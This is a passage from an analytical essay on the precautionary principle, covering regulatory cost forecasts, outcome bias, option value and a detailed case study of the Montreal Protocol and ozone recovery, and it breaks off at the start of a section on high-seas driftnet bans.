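Some industries have also worked to keep the evidence unclear. Tobacco companies promoted the phrase "sound science" for research that supported their position, and makers of leaded petrol described the usual levels of lead in people's blood as natural and therefore safe. More than 40 years of research and argument passed before governments acted on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Manufactured doubt can keep a real danger classed as unresolved, and a ban can do the same for a harmless product.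 A scorecard may therefore undercount both kinds of error, and nobody has measured which undercount is larger.

Another reply is that complying with regulations, which opponents often warn will be ruinously expensive, has frequently cost less than forecast. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson 1999) compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. One cause of the overestimates was that firms developed cheaper ways to comply than anyone had expected.

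Some rules also cost less than forecast because they reduced pollution by less than forecast. If a rule removes 70 tonnes of a pollutant instead of the expected 100, firms will probably spend less, but the public will also benefit less. Harrington and colleagues therefore suspected that regulators had overestimated the rules' benefits too. Later reviews by the same research organisation, Resources for the Future, also suggest this. *Presume Much*, an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, reports that regulators had overestimated benefits by at least 25 percent in 10 of the 22 cases examined, underestimated them in six and been fairly accurate in the other six.

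Later surveys have often divided each forecast by the actual cost and found an average above one. This does not prove that the forecasts were exaggerated, because the average can exceed one even when they are right in total. Suppose that regulators expect two rules to cost $100 million each, and that one costs $50 million and the other $150 million. The total matches the forecast, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

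Governments could settle more of this dispute by checking the results of their own regulations, but they rarely do. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, found peer-reviewed studies of actual costs for 13 major EPA rules. They note that every US administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess existing regulations, but that the resulting reviews seldom compare the costs and benefits that followed.

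Even a complete set of such studies would answer only part of the critics' case. Harrington and colleagues measured direct costs, which are mostly what firms spend to comply. That spending may be most of the cost of a rule that requires a filter on a chimney, but the largest loss from a ban on a useful product may be what people go without, which does not appear in any firm's accounts.

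## The view that later science is the wrong test of an earlier decision

Some people would judge a precautionary restriction by the evidence the government had at the time, the size of the possible harm and the cost of preventing it, because a government can use only the evidence it has. They think supporters and critics of precaution are both using the wrong test when they try to settle their argument by checking how past restrictions turned out. A family that insures its house has not made a mistake if the house never burns down. Similarly, a ban may have been a good decision even if what it banned later proved harmless, and a government may have made a bad decision if it allowed a dangerous activity and was lucky.

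The comparison with insurance does not justify every precaution. A family that pays $5,000 a year to insure a $10,000 shed has almost certainly made a bad decision, even if the shed burns down that year. Anyone judging a ban this way still has to know how likely the harm was, how serious it could be and how much the ban would cost.

### Outcome bias

Most people find it hard not to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome is no evidence of how well the person chose. Psychologists call this habit outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the original experiments and quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

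In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician performed a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the version with the good outcome scored 0.7 points higher. The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome ought to affect the ratings. Seven said it should not, but as a group those seven had rated the successful decisions higher.

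The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more than the odds. A man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his choice of the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 when it would have won. A regulator who bans a product that turns out to be safe is much like the man who took the $200 and missed a win.

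*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a much larger repeat of the first experiment, with 692 people recruited online. The repeat also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Outcomes are still useful evidence in some situations. Baron and Hershey point out that if we do not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result may be a sign of carelessness. We can also use the results of many similar decisions to estimate the odds. Suppose governments put the chance of harm at 30 percent in ten unrelated cases, and all ten activities prove harmless. If the estimates were right, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so we should suspect that the governments had exaggerated the danger. Later science may therefore be better evidence about a long series of treaties than about whether any one of them was wise.

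### Why waiting can be worth more than going ahead

The economic argument for judging a ban by what could be expected when it was adopted dates mainly from two 1974 papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits and justify some restriction. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk, because the averages leave out the chance to change course later, which planners lose once the forest is destroyed.

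Suppose an activity yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but its first use has a 0.3 probability of causing an irreversible loss of 50. If the government waits one period, it will learn from research whether the danger is real.

If the government allows the activity now, it can expect 20 in benefits and 0.3 × 50 = 15 in harm, a net gain of 5. If it waits, it gives up the first period's benefit and then allows the activity only if the research clears it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

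The expected value of waiting is 2 higher than that of the best decision the government could commit to today. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines this difference as the option value. Yet 70 percent of the time, the research will show that the activity is harmless, and the delay will look needless. A government that faced this choice repeatedly and always chose correctly would produce far more false positives than justified restrictions.

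The answer changes if people can undo the harm. Suppose the harm is only 10 and ends when use stops. The government can then allow the activity, find out whether it is harmful, and stop it if it is. It can expect 10 from the first period and 7 from the second, minus 3 in harm, for a total of 14. Waiting is still worth only 7, so it is now the wrong choice.

| Type of harm | Decision | Result if harmful (0.3) | Result if harmless (0.7) | Expected value |
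|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of 50 | Allow now | −30 | 20 | 5 |
| Irreversible loss of 50 | Wait | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Loss of 10 that ends with use | Allow now | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Loss of 10 that ends with use | Wait | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Waiting also has no value unless somebody learns something in the meantime. Fisher (1997) sets out the general rule in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A government that expects to learn has an expected payoff equal to the average of the best choices, E[max(ban, allow)]. One that expects to learn nothing gets only the better of the two averages, max(E[ban], E[allow]), which is never larger. In the example with the irreversible loss, the expected payoff with learning is 7. Without learning, a government that waited would face the same gamble in the second period for a benefit of only 10. Its expected payoff from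 allowing the activity then would be 10 − 15 = −5, which is worse than keeping the ban. Waiting would therefore be worth nothing, and the government should allow the activity at once for an expected gain of 5.

When harm builds up gradually, as it does with many pollutants, the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less caution now. A government that waits can fit its measures to the danger once it knows more, which favours "learn then act". But it may then have to make deeper and more painful cuts, which favours "act then learn". Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a product whose damage depends on how much people have used in total. They found that expected scientific progress justifies using less now only if people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion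 to risk. In one standard model of preferences, this is true only if a 1 percent rise in consumption reduces the value of a further unit by less than 1 percent. They call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

Preventive measures can be irreversible too. The OECD uses the example of climate change, where governments risk permanent warming if they wait and unrecoverable spending if they act. It also notes that researchers have seldom measured option value for environmental decisions. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that uncertainty mattered much less than the value placed on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

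### The sugar beet study

*Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2003) applies this kind of reasoning to the EU's 1998 moratorium on genetically modified crops. It studies sugar beet modified to survive a broad-spectrum weedkiller, which lets farmers spray the whole field. The main fears were that pollen would carry the new genes to wild relatives and that farmland would lose biodiversity. The paper looks at the choice as it stood in 1995, the year before American farmers began growing modified crops commercially.

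Their model has three main quantities. W is the net benefit to farmers, which stops if they stop planting the crop. R is the lasting benefit to society, such as less damage from pesticides, and I is the lasting cost. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government would approve the crop if W were larger than I − R. Demont and colleagues set a higher bar:

W > h × (I − R)

The hurdle rate, h, is greater than one because approval gives up the chance to wait. Nobody knew the size of I, so they rearranged the formula to find the largest lasting cost that the EU should tolerate:

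I* = R + W/h

The estimate of W is based on a model of the sugar market and the assumption that farmers would eventually plant the new beet on 75 percent of the area, adopting it half as fast as American farmers had adopted similar soybeans. The benefit was €199 a year for each hectare of modified beet, or about €169 million a year in total. Growers would have received all of it, because the EU fixed sugar prices, and the estimate leaves out the seed companies' profits. R was only €1.59 per hectare.

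Demont and colleagues based the hurdle rate on how much growers' profit margins had fluctuated between 1973 and 1995. Averaging the national rates gives a hurdle rate of 1.67 and a tolerable cost of €121 per hectare, or €103 million a year, which is €0.69 for each EU household. If a single authority decided for the whole EU, the national fluctuations would largely cancel out, the hurdle rate would fall to 1.04 and the tolerable cost would rise to €1.10 per household. They consider the lower figure more realistic but round the result to about €1. They conclude that the moratorium was justified for this crop if households valued its possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more.

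The threshold is low mainly because roughly 150 million EU households shared a modest benefit. It would have been about €1.15 with no allowance for option value. The same tolerable total comes to between €369 and €587 a year for each beet grower. Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, found the same pattern for modified maize, where a very small worry per person can outweigh a substantial loss per farm, and described it as a problem for decision makers.

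Demont and colleagues did not measure whether households did value the risk at €1. They pointed to evidence that Europeans would pay to avoid modified food, and doubted that people would accept the perceived loss of biodiversity for less than €1. But *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), which reports the same range of tolerable costs per hectare, describes the environmental cost as unlikely to exceed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because people may fear a much larger loss than the real one. However, if a government counts the fear itself as a cost, it can justify banning almost any unpopular technology.

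Another important limitation of the study is that its model treats the irreversible costs as known, although Demont and colleagues acknowledge that these costs were highly uncertain. Because the uncertainty in their hurdle rate is about farmers' profits, they estimated the value of waiting to see how profitable the beet would be, whereas supporters of the moratorium wanted to wait for evidence about its dangers. Waiting for that evidence could have been worth much more, or almost nothing if nobody was likely to produce it.

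### Stated odds and temporary bans

Judging decisions by their prospects can excuse any ban if nobody stated the probabilities beforehand. In the worked example with the irreversible loss, waiting is right if the probability of harm is 0.3. At 0.2, allowing the activity at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8. The two choices are equal at 0.25, so an official who had thought the probability was 0.2 could later defend a ban by claiming to have thought it was 0.3. None of the texts behind the four regimes gives a probability of harm.

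The odds are also hard to work out afterwards. Baron and Hershey describe experiments from 1975 in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had turned out and asked what probability others would have given that result without knowing it. The people who knew the result guessed too high. This hindsight bias makes an old ban look foolish if the activity proved harmless and obviously right if it proved dangerous. Governments can best guard against it by recording their estimates of the probability, the harm and the forgone benefit when they decide. For older decisions, we have to rely on what scientists and officials wrote at the time.

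Sometimes nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of harm. In *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle*, Henry and Henry (2026) show that, for a wide class of preferences, planners who disregard scientifically ambiguous options make worse decisions than they could. This is a good reason to take poorly understood dangers seriously, but it does not show that a ban is the best response to any particular one.

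Option value also depends on research continuing during the ban. If a ban removes the reason to pay for studies, as critics of precaution argue, it also removes much of the benefit of waiting. French law partly addresses this by requiring the authorities to assess the risk and keep their measures "provisional and proportionate" (Article 5 of the Environmental Charter, quoted in the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The precautionary principle*).

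Finally, the government has to lift the ban if the activity proves safe. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* notes that governments rarely remove regulations, so the decision to regulate can be hard to reverse. In the worked example, waiting is worth 7 only if the government is certain to lift a mistaken ban. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it will, waiting is worth 3.5, less than the 5 from allowing the activity immediately. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance is above about 71 percent. This reasoning fits the Montreal Protocol, which is reviewed every four years, much better than the rules on radioactive waste, which are reviewed every 25 years.

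### Four points in dispute

The three views differ on four points:

1. **What counts as an error.** Hansen and Tickner count only restrictions on activities that later evidence has cleared, while critics would count many more. For people who judge the decision itself, an error is a choice that was poor on the evidence of the time.
2. **How large forgone benefits are.** Supporters of early action expect them to be modest, and critics expect them to be large. Anyone who uses option value needs an estimate, since forgone benefits are the price of waiting.
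3. **Whether mistaken restrictions get undone.** Hansen and Tickner expect regulators to notice their mistakes quickly, and critics expect mistaken bans to last. If the critics are right, the option value of a ban may be small or even negative.
4. **Whether to judge outcomes or decisions.** Supporters and critics of early action mostly argue about how restrictions turned out. Option value gives a reason to accept many needless restrictions in order to avoid a few irreversible losses, but only if the odds and the stakes were as governments believed.

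## Ozone: what was known in 1987 and what was found afterwards

The Montreal Protocol is the favorite example of supporters of early action. We can judge it by both the evidence of the time and its results, because the negotiators left a good record of what they knew in September 1987 and scientists have monitored the ozone layer closely since.

### The hypothesis of 1974

CFCs sold well because they react with almost nothing. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and manufacturers had tested them by the usual industrial standards and declared them safe. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the treaty, told the US Senate that nobody had considered what CFCs might do high in the atmosphere (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

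In 1973 two scientists at the University of Michigan, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, were studying the exhaust of NASA's rockets. They theorised that chlorine in the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone, could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. Very little chlorine seemed to be up there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified a large and growing source. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift slowly upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through two reactions:

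Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone (O₃) in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. In the second, it gives that atom up to a free oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can react again. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound. Some CFCs survive for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

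Chemists could measure both reactions in the laboratory, and by the late 1970s instruments on balloons had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. The size of the eventual loss was much harder to establish, because estimates depended on computer models of many competing reactions, some of which remove chlorine from the cycle.

### Ten years of changing forecasts

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question four times. Its panels estimated how much of the world's ozone would disappear after roughly a century if CFC emissions stayed near their then-current level.

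| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| *Halocarbons* (1976) | 6 to 7.5 percent (range 2 to 20) |
| *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979) | 16.5 percent (range 5 to 28) |
| *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) | 5 to 9 percent |
| *Causes and Effects of Changes in Stratospheric Ozone* (1984) | 2 to 4 percent |

The estimates changed because chemists kept measuring the reactions more accurately. In 1977, for example, they found that one reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds was much faster than they had thought, which helped to double the predicted ozone loss. Later measurements of other reactions lowered the estimate again. By 1984 the danger looked smaller than at any time since the Academy's first report, and opponents of regulation could reasonably ask why anyone should give up such useful chemicals to prevent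 a loss of 2 to 4 percent a century later.

All four panels concluded that CFCs would destroy some ozone, but their models covered only reactions between gases. The worst damage turned out to depend on reactions on the surface of cloud particles. A government that took the falling estimates as evidence of a shrinking danger would therefore have been badly misled, and it could not have known this from the panels' published ranges.

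### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Ozone recovered later each spring, but the seasonal loss had grown quickly since about 1979.

No model had predicted the ozone loss over Antarctica, and scientists proposed three main explanations: chlorine from CFCs was reacting on the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter, winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. Researchers could test these by measuring gases in the atmosphere. High chlorine monoxide would support the CFC explanation, and high nitrogen oxides would support the solar one. A team led by Susan Solomon went to Antarctica in 1986 and found unusually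 high chlorine compounds and low nitrogen dioxide. This was strong evidence against the solar explanation, but it did not rule out a contribution from the winds.

A much larger expedition was in the field when the negotiators met in Montreal. It used balloons, satellites, a DC-8 fitted as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane that could fly into the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the treaty, instruments on the spy plane measured chlorine monoxide at about a hundred times its normal level, and ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The scientists announced their first results about two weeks later.

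### How much scientists agreed on in 1987

Benedick concludes that the treaty rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts". Thirty years of measurements had not shown a statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet light showed a decrease, although a thinner ozone layer should have caused an increase. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

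He may have understated the strength of the science, since weaker evidence makes the diplomats look bolder. Researchers had confirmed the central reactions in the laboratory and found the predicted chemicals in the stratosphere. About 150 scientists from several countries had also just completed a joint review, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages and gave governments a common body of evidence. Hardly any specialist still argued that chlorine from CFCs would leave ozone unaffected, but specialists disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose, how soon, and whether the loss had begun.

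The Montreal Protocol was therefore precautionary, but governments were acting on more than suspicion. The mechanism of ozone depletion was well supported, although the size of its effects was uncertain. Their first measures suited that state of knowledge, since they agreed to halve CFC use over more than a decade and kept the right to revise the plan.

### How new evidence tightened the cuts

The uncertainty about whether ozone loss had begun lasted only six more months. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA and other agencies, published a reanalysis of satellite and ground-station measurements. After allowing for natural cycles, the panel found that average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, with winter losses of up to 6 percent. That band includes most of North America, Europe,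 Russia, northern China and Japan. The panel also concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

These findings changed minds quickly. On 4 March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Before the end of the month, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

These findings also meant that the treaty was too weak. The models behind it had predicted neither the Antarctic hole nor the losses further north, so they were probably underestimating future losses too. According to Benedick, scientists now calculated that the hole would be permanent if chlorine stayed at its then-current level of about three parts per billion. To close it, governments had to bring chlorine back to the two parts per billion of the early 1970s. Halving CFC use could not do that, because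 CFCs last so long that even much lower emissions would have added them to the atmosphere faster than natural processes removed them.

The treaty allows two kinds of change, and governments have used both repeatedly. An adjustment tightens the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers. Governments try to agree on it by consensus but can fall back on a vote, and the new limit binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

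| Meeting | Rule on CFCs for industrial countries | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 percent cut by 1998 | Freeze in halons |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End of two chlorinated solvents; fund to help developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End of halons by 1994; first limits on HCFCs and on methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Phase-down of HFCs |

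Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs. Over the years the parties extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence* that, with no restrictions, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe would quadruple by 2100. Under the original 1987 cuts, the rates would still double. Under the later Copenhagen rules, they would rise by about 10 percent, peak around 2060 and then decline. Most of the credit that people now give to the Montreal Protocol therefore belongs to the version that governments had revised after the scientific dispute was largely over. The precautionary cuts of 1987 were inadequate on their own, but the original treaty set up the institutions for the later version and started industry looking for substitutes.

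### Models of a world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without regulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They used a climate model that includes the chemistry of the stratosphere, and assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, the world loses 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The polar holes last all year. In the 2050s the tropical stratosphere becomes cold enough for the Antarctic kind of ozone destruction to begin there, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there almost vanishes within about five years. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

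Stolarski worked on the study more than three decades after his paper on rocket exhaust. He told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty had worked better than he expected.

Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, studied a shorter period and used observed weather. They calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011. Ozone over the northern middle latitudes would have fallen by about 15 percent, more than twice the actual loss.

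Paul Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. Again assuming 3 percent growth in CFCs, they estimated that plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The extra carbon dioxide would have warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1°C, and the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases, by another 1.7°C. The plant estimate is less certain than the CFC estimate because it extrapolates from experiments with much smaller increases in ultraviolet light.

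The long simulations are good evidence that CFCs were dangerous, but they exaggerate what the treaty achieved. Newman and colleagues assume that governments would have let production grow for decades while people sunburned within minutes and crops failed. Some would surely have banned CFCs on their own long before 2065. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied emissions in 61 countries and found that, before the treaty's limits took effect, many had already cut CFCs by more than it required. They suggested that the early treaty mostly formalized cuts that countries would have made anyway.

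That may be true of rich countries in the late 1980s, but it is less plausible for the rest of the world. China and India stayed out of the original treaty and joined only after its members, meeting in London, had promised money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, which made staying out expensive. The treaty itself probably made the phase-out global and quick. The models cannot estimate the size of this effect because they do not forecast what governments would have done without the treaty.

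### Signs of recovery

Concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. But the size of the hole also depends on the weather, so a few years of small holes are weak evidence of recovery. The WMO (2026) bulletin ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, as NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported in November. Strong winds around the pole had kept the air inside unusually cold. The agency's figures suggest that the 2026 hole would have been roughly 10 to 20 percent larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

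Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, used a method from climate science to separate the effect of the chemicals from that of the weather. They used models to work out the pattern that falling chlorine should produce in each month and at each altitude. Then they looked for that pattern in satellite measurements from 2005 onwards and checked whether natural variation alone could have created it. With measurements up to 2018, they could rule that out with 95 percent confidence. This is better evidence than a shrinking hole, because weather changes would be unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern.

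Some measurements are less encouraging. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* (2023) reports a 26 percent loss of ozone since 2004 in the core of the hole, measured in October in the middle of the stratosphere. The paper links the loss to changes in the air descending inside the polar vortex. The finding covers only one month and one range of altitudes, and it casts doubt on the speed of the recovery much more than on its cause.

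Every four years the WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint scientific assessment. In the 2022 edition, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments kept to current policies. The executive summary of the next edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has appeared, and the full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

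Those dates depend on compliance. In 2018 atmospheric scientists discovered that someone was producing CFC-11 again, despite a worldwide ban since 2010, and later traced much of it to eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the emissions up to that time had probably done very little damage. In a worse case, where factories had put much more CFC-11 into insulating foam and did not stop for another ten years, recovery would take about two years longer.

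The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products may matter more. The parties left this use unrestricted because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of the chemicals would escape and that the use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3.6 percent escapes and that production is rising. It estimates that ozone over the middle latitudes will recover six to 11 years late if nothing changes.

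### Costs and benefits

Governments had reason from the start to expect the treaty's benefits to exceed its costs. In a 1988 analysis, the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. The EPA assumed that CFC use would otherwise have kept growing, and it put a high value on preventing deaths many decades away, but benefits a hundred times smaller would still have exceeded the costs.

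The best-known global estimate comes from *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study for the Canadian government that covers 1987 to 2060.

| Effect, 1987 to 2060 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the chemicals | $235 billion |
| Damage avoided to fisheries | $238 billion |
| Damage avoided to farming | $191 billion |
| Damage avoided to materials such as plastics | $30 billion |
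| Skin cancers avoided | 20.6 million |
| Deaths from skin cancer avoided | 333,500 |
| Cataracts avoided | 129 million |

The monetary benefits total $459 billion, nearly twice the cost, and exclude health. The figures for fisheries and farming are the weakest, because researchers knew little about how fish and crops respond to extra ultraviolet light, but the conclusion does not depend on them. If those benefits were zero, the world would have paid about $700,000 for each death avoided, without adjusting for the costs coming first, and would have prevented the cataracts at no extra cost. A more recent EPA estimate of deaths avoided is much larger, at 2.3 million among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The difference is largely due to the longer period, since ozone loss without the treaty would become extreme only after the middle of this century.

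Replacing CFCs was also cheaper than officials had forecast. The EPA's estimate of the cost per kilogram fell by about 30 percent between 1988 and the early 1990s, even though the goal had changed from halving production to ending it. Electronics firms, for instance, found they could clean circuit boards with water or soap, or change the process so the boards needed no cleaning.

People gave up little because substitutes took over most uses of CFCs and halons. They kept their refrigerators and hardly noticed the new propellants in their spray cans. Asthma inhalers were an exception. When the United States withdrew the last CFC inhalers at the end of 2008, patients had to switch from cheap generics to patented inhalers. Anupam Jena and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2015) that the average amount insured patients paid per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after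 the ban, and that they used slightly fewer inhalers. Inhalers accounted for a tiny share of CFC emissions, so the ban did little for the ozone layer. Aircraft makers also still have no fully satisfactory replacement for halons in some fire extinguishers.

### The warming effect of the substitutes

Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete it. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the HFC most common in car air conditioners warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. By 2016, global use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. This warming is the kind of countervailing risk that Graham and Wiener describe.

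Replacing CFCs with HFCs still helped the climate overall. The CFC that HFCs replaced in refrigerators and cars is more than 10,000 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide, so each kilogram replaced was a clear gain. The problem was the growth of air conditioning. HFC emissions were on course to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

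In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent. Industrial countries have until 2036 and developing countries until 2045 or 2047. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. So far 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment. Global use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

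The atmosphere still contains more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of chemical manufacture, than countries' reported emissions can explain. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked for further analysis at their November 2026 meeting and encouraged countries to share their measurements, but made neither step compulsory.

Although scientists knew in the 1980s that these gases trap heat, the parties agreed to limit them only after seven years of negotiation, almost three decades after the original treaty. They could at least use the treaty's existing arrangements, including its fund, expert panels and national reporting system.

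### Too late to prevent the hole

Some people consider the Montreal Protocol an example of late action. Governments signed it in 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland published their warning about ozone depletion and after the ozone hole had opened. The European Environment Agency included the ozone layer among the cases in *Late lessons*.

The chemistry limited what governments could have done to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. The collapse began once chlorine passed about two parts per billion, and it had reached roughly that level by the early 1970s. To prevent the hole, governments would have had to end almost all emissions within a few years of 1974, based on a new hypothesis and without knowing that a threshold existed.

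An early worldwide ban on CFC spray cans would have been a cheap and less drastic step. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants that often cost less. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but most other countries did not. A worldwide ban would have made the ozone hole smaller and shorter-lived, but would not have prevented it, because CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents was growing and had few ready substitutes.

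Chlorine over Antarctica rose for about 20 years after 1980, and the 2022 assessment projects that ozone there will return to its 1980 level around 2066, some 66 years after the rise ended. Each year of rising chlorine therefore added about three years to the recovery. This ratio is crude because emissions changed from year to year, but it suggests that even a partial ban five years earlier could have brought the recovery forward by several years at little expense.

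## High-seas driftnets: evidence before and after the ban

Crews hauled up dead dolphins, seabirds and turtles, so nobody doubted that driftnets killed them. The dispute was over whether the nets killed enough animals to reduce their populations. Governments agreed to stop the fishing before scientists could answer that question for most species.

### The squid fishery and the two resolutions

The largest high-seas driftnet fishery caught neon flying squid in the North Pacific. Japanese boats started it in 1978, and Korean and Taiwanese boats soon joined. According to a review by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), crews set a wall of nylon mesh about ten metres deep in the late afternoon, left it to drift at the surface and began hauling before dawn. In 1989 a typical Japanese boat set 39 to 50 kilometres of net a night. Other fleets used driftnets for salmon, or nets with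 a wider mesh for tuna and marlin.

In its 1989 resolution, the UN General Assembly set 30 June 1992 as the date for moratoria on high-seas driftnet fishing, except in regions with effective conservation measures. It also asked countries to stop expanding the fishery immediately and to review the evidence by June 1991. In its 1991 resolution, it dropped the exception and called on countries to halve their driftnet fishing by mid-1992 and end it by 31 December that year.

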